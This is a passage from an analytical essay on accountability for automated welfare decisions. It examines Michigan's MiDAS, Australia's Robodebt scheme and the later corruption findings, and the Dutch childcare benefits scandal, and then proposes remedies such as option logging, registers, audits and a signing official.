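An appeal officer who knows the law well may still replace the cut with a warning. This helps the claimant, but the officer will probably think she has corrected a harsh caseworker. If the agency imposes 10,000 such cuts a year and 60 of the 100 people who appeal win, the other 9,940 cuts stand and the menu stays the same.

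Michigan's unemployment agency replaced about 400 staff who had reviewed claims with a system called MiDAS. Currie and Stewart, in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, describe how the system sent people a letter asking whether they had intentionally given false information, with no space for an explanation. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could stop their benefits and take money from their wages. People who appealed won 92 per cent of the time. A success rate that high should have pointed to a fault in the system, but an appeal decides only the case of the person who brings it.

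The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's new review tribunal publish first-instance social security decisions with important legal conclusions, and that departments bring such decisions to the attention of senior officials. This would alert officials when a tribunal finds a legal error. It would do little about an option missing from the software, because a tribunal may correct the resulting decision without noticing the omission.

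### Does software create a new gap?

Most of this could happen without a computer. An agency could print a form with only two boxes, and the official who designed it could retire. Finland's Kela, for example, dropped the passages about smaller cuts from written instructions. Software mainly makes an old problem worse, in two ways. Caseworkers can't add an option to a menu the way a clerk could write "warning" in the margin of a paper form. An update can also replace a menu without leaving a copy that a court could find, while an old paper form may survive in an archive.

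Machine learning may add a newer problem. If a model narrows the caseworker's options separately for each claimant, even its designer may be unable to say why a particular claimant could not be given a warning. Agencies sometimes accept this. Well and colleagues cite research on New York City's children's services, where staff preferred a more accurate model to one whose results they could explain. Officials' motives can also be unclear, but a tribunal can at least question an official about them.

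Software could also make the gap smaller than it was with paper forms. A system can automatically record who changed a menu, when, and on whose instructions, while few offices kept such records for their forms.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits, is an example of a system with hardly any caseworker to blame. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the system used an average.

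Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. It would then notify her that she owed money, and she would have to prove that she did not.

*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the cost to A$2.4 billion.

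The tool calculated debts as its designers intended, and a clerk applying the same policy by hand could have produced the same unlawful debts. The policy was at fault because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the departments already held data showing that many claimants' incomes were unstable.

Clerks could not have produced 794,000 debts cheaply. At one hour per debt, the work would have taken about 480 people a year, and some might have refused to continue. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The tool therefore explains much of the scale of the harm but very little of its illegality. Carney notes that researchers largely agree about the harm but disagree more about how much law, bureaucracy and technology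 each contributed.

Management was also at fault. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* observes that many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the system's results. The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff about new programmes and give them a proper way to report problems.

Holding individuals to account took much longer than repaying the victims. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in June 2024 to investigate. The NACC said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not itself impose a sanction, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It later opened an investigation and reported in March 2026.

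The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department's officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

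The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The weakness of holding ministers to account is that they can answer for a scheme only as well as officials have informed them about it. Both corruption findings also concern what officials told other people, rather than the averaging formula that did the damage.

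### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch scandal, officials checked by hand the applications that the tax authorities' algorithm had flagged. But the algorithm helped determine which families came under suspicion, so both it and the people who made nationality one of its criteria are to blame for the discrimination.

The amount families had to repay depended on how the authorities read the law, not on the model. They read it as requiring parents to return the whole benefit even if they could not account for a small part of it. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the costs could have to repay all €10,000. An unbiased model would have spared some families with dual nationality but ruined other families instead.

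The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate amount. The milder option had been lawful all along, but a legal interpretation had hidden it from officials as effectively as a menu that left it out. Law and policy therefore explain most of the financial ruin, while the algorithm partly explains why it fell unequally. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, the tax authorities, parliament itself and the administrative courts.

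The government resigned the following month. In Bovens's terms, this was collective accountability, which he thinks can suit a cabinet. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the March 2021 election and stayed in office until 2024. The data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another. The tax authorities could hardly be punished criminally as an organisation because Dutch law, Bovens notes, accepts the criminal liability of local public bodies but not of organs of the state.

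Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester on why checks on automated welfare systems fail. The reasons include secrecy, political pressure for strict conditions, complicated appeals and a lack of legal aid. Of these, only secrecy has much to do with software.

### Remedies before a tool goes live

Green proposes that an agency justify a tool publicly before using it, with evidence that human oversight works. Australia has adopted a narrower check. The Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on the budget process are now in force. These requirements might well have stopped Robodebt, which was unlawful from the start. But an agency can meet them without showing that its staff would notice a tool's mistakes.

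Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service's algorithm before it became compulsory. A check before launch can therefore stop a tool, even one that a court later accepts. The dispute was about the legal basis, so nobody had to test whether advisers could correct the algorithm. Nobody has yet trialled Green's full proposal.

The Royal Commission also wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, along with published rules and independent monitoring, both of which the Ombudsman later found lacking in aged care. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. But according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney says it has not implemented the framework or the monitoring body. She introduced a bill to create both in September 2026. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham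 gia quyết định hành chính*, the bill was still before the lower house in early November, and the Attorney-General's Department, whose public consultation ended in January 2025, had given no date for its own draft bill.

In the one recent test of published rules, in aged care, the Ombudsman could not yet say whether experts could reproduce people's results from what the department had released.

The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, is also calling for a public register of automated systems. The Netherlands has had one since December 2022. A register's effect depends partly on its definitions. The definition in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* covers software that recommends a decision or guides an official through the relevant facts. Carney's definition excludes software that only aids an official, so a register based on it would omit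 the two-option screen. Even with a complete register, the claimant would learn only that the agency uses a sanctions tool, unless the entry also listed the options the tool leaves out.

### Remedies once a tool is in use

If the system logged the options it showed, an appeal body could check whether the caseworker was shown every lawful option, which it cannot do now. For each decision, the system would record the responses the law allowed, the ones shown on screen and the version of the menu in use. At one kilobyte per decision, 100,000 decisions would take up about 100 megabytes, so storage would cost little. The legal work would be harder, because a lawyer has to list the lawful options first and update the list when the law changes.

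The Austrian pilot distinguished the computer's estimate from the adviser's, and the Australian Senate's aged care bill would require decision notices to make a similar distinction. This helps a reviewer see who decided what, but not which options were missing. America's eCAT has the same weakness.

Agencies have more experience with independent audit, and the results are mixed. An audit exposed weaknesses in Catalonia's prison tool, but Spain's interior ministry never accepted an offer to have VioGén audited. In 2017 the Australian Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, but an official misled the investigation and the scheme continued. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. Even with better information, the Ombudsman may not get a department to act. In 2026 the aged care department only "noted" the Ombudsman's main recommendation. An audit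 body that can inspect a system but not suspend it depends on ministers to act, and those ministers may have approved the system.

The remaining remedy is to make one senior official responsible for the list of options the software gives caseworkers. She would sign the list, give a reason for each lawful response it omits, and answer questions about it from courts and parliament. Australia's System Governor may become a partial example, but the planned role involves correcting individual results more than explaining the formula. The official could also become a crumple zone herself, taking the blame for the list, if she signs it without the budget or authority to change it.

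The official would have to remain responsible for her decision after leaving the job. The Royal Commission wanted the public service commissioner to be able to investigate former agency heads, because a decision's consequences may appear only after the person who made it has left. An official who knew she might have to defend the two-option menu in ten years would have a good reason to ask, before signing, what had happened to the warning.
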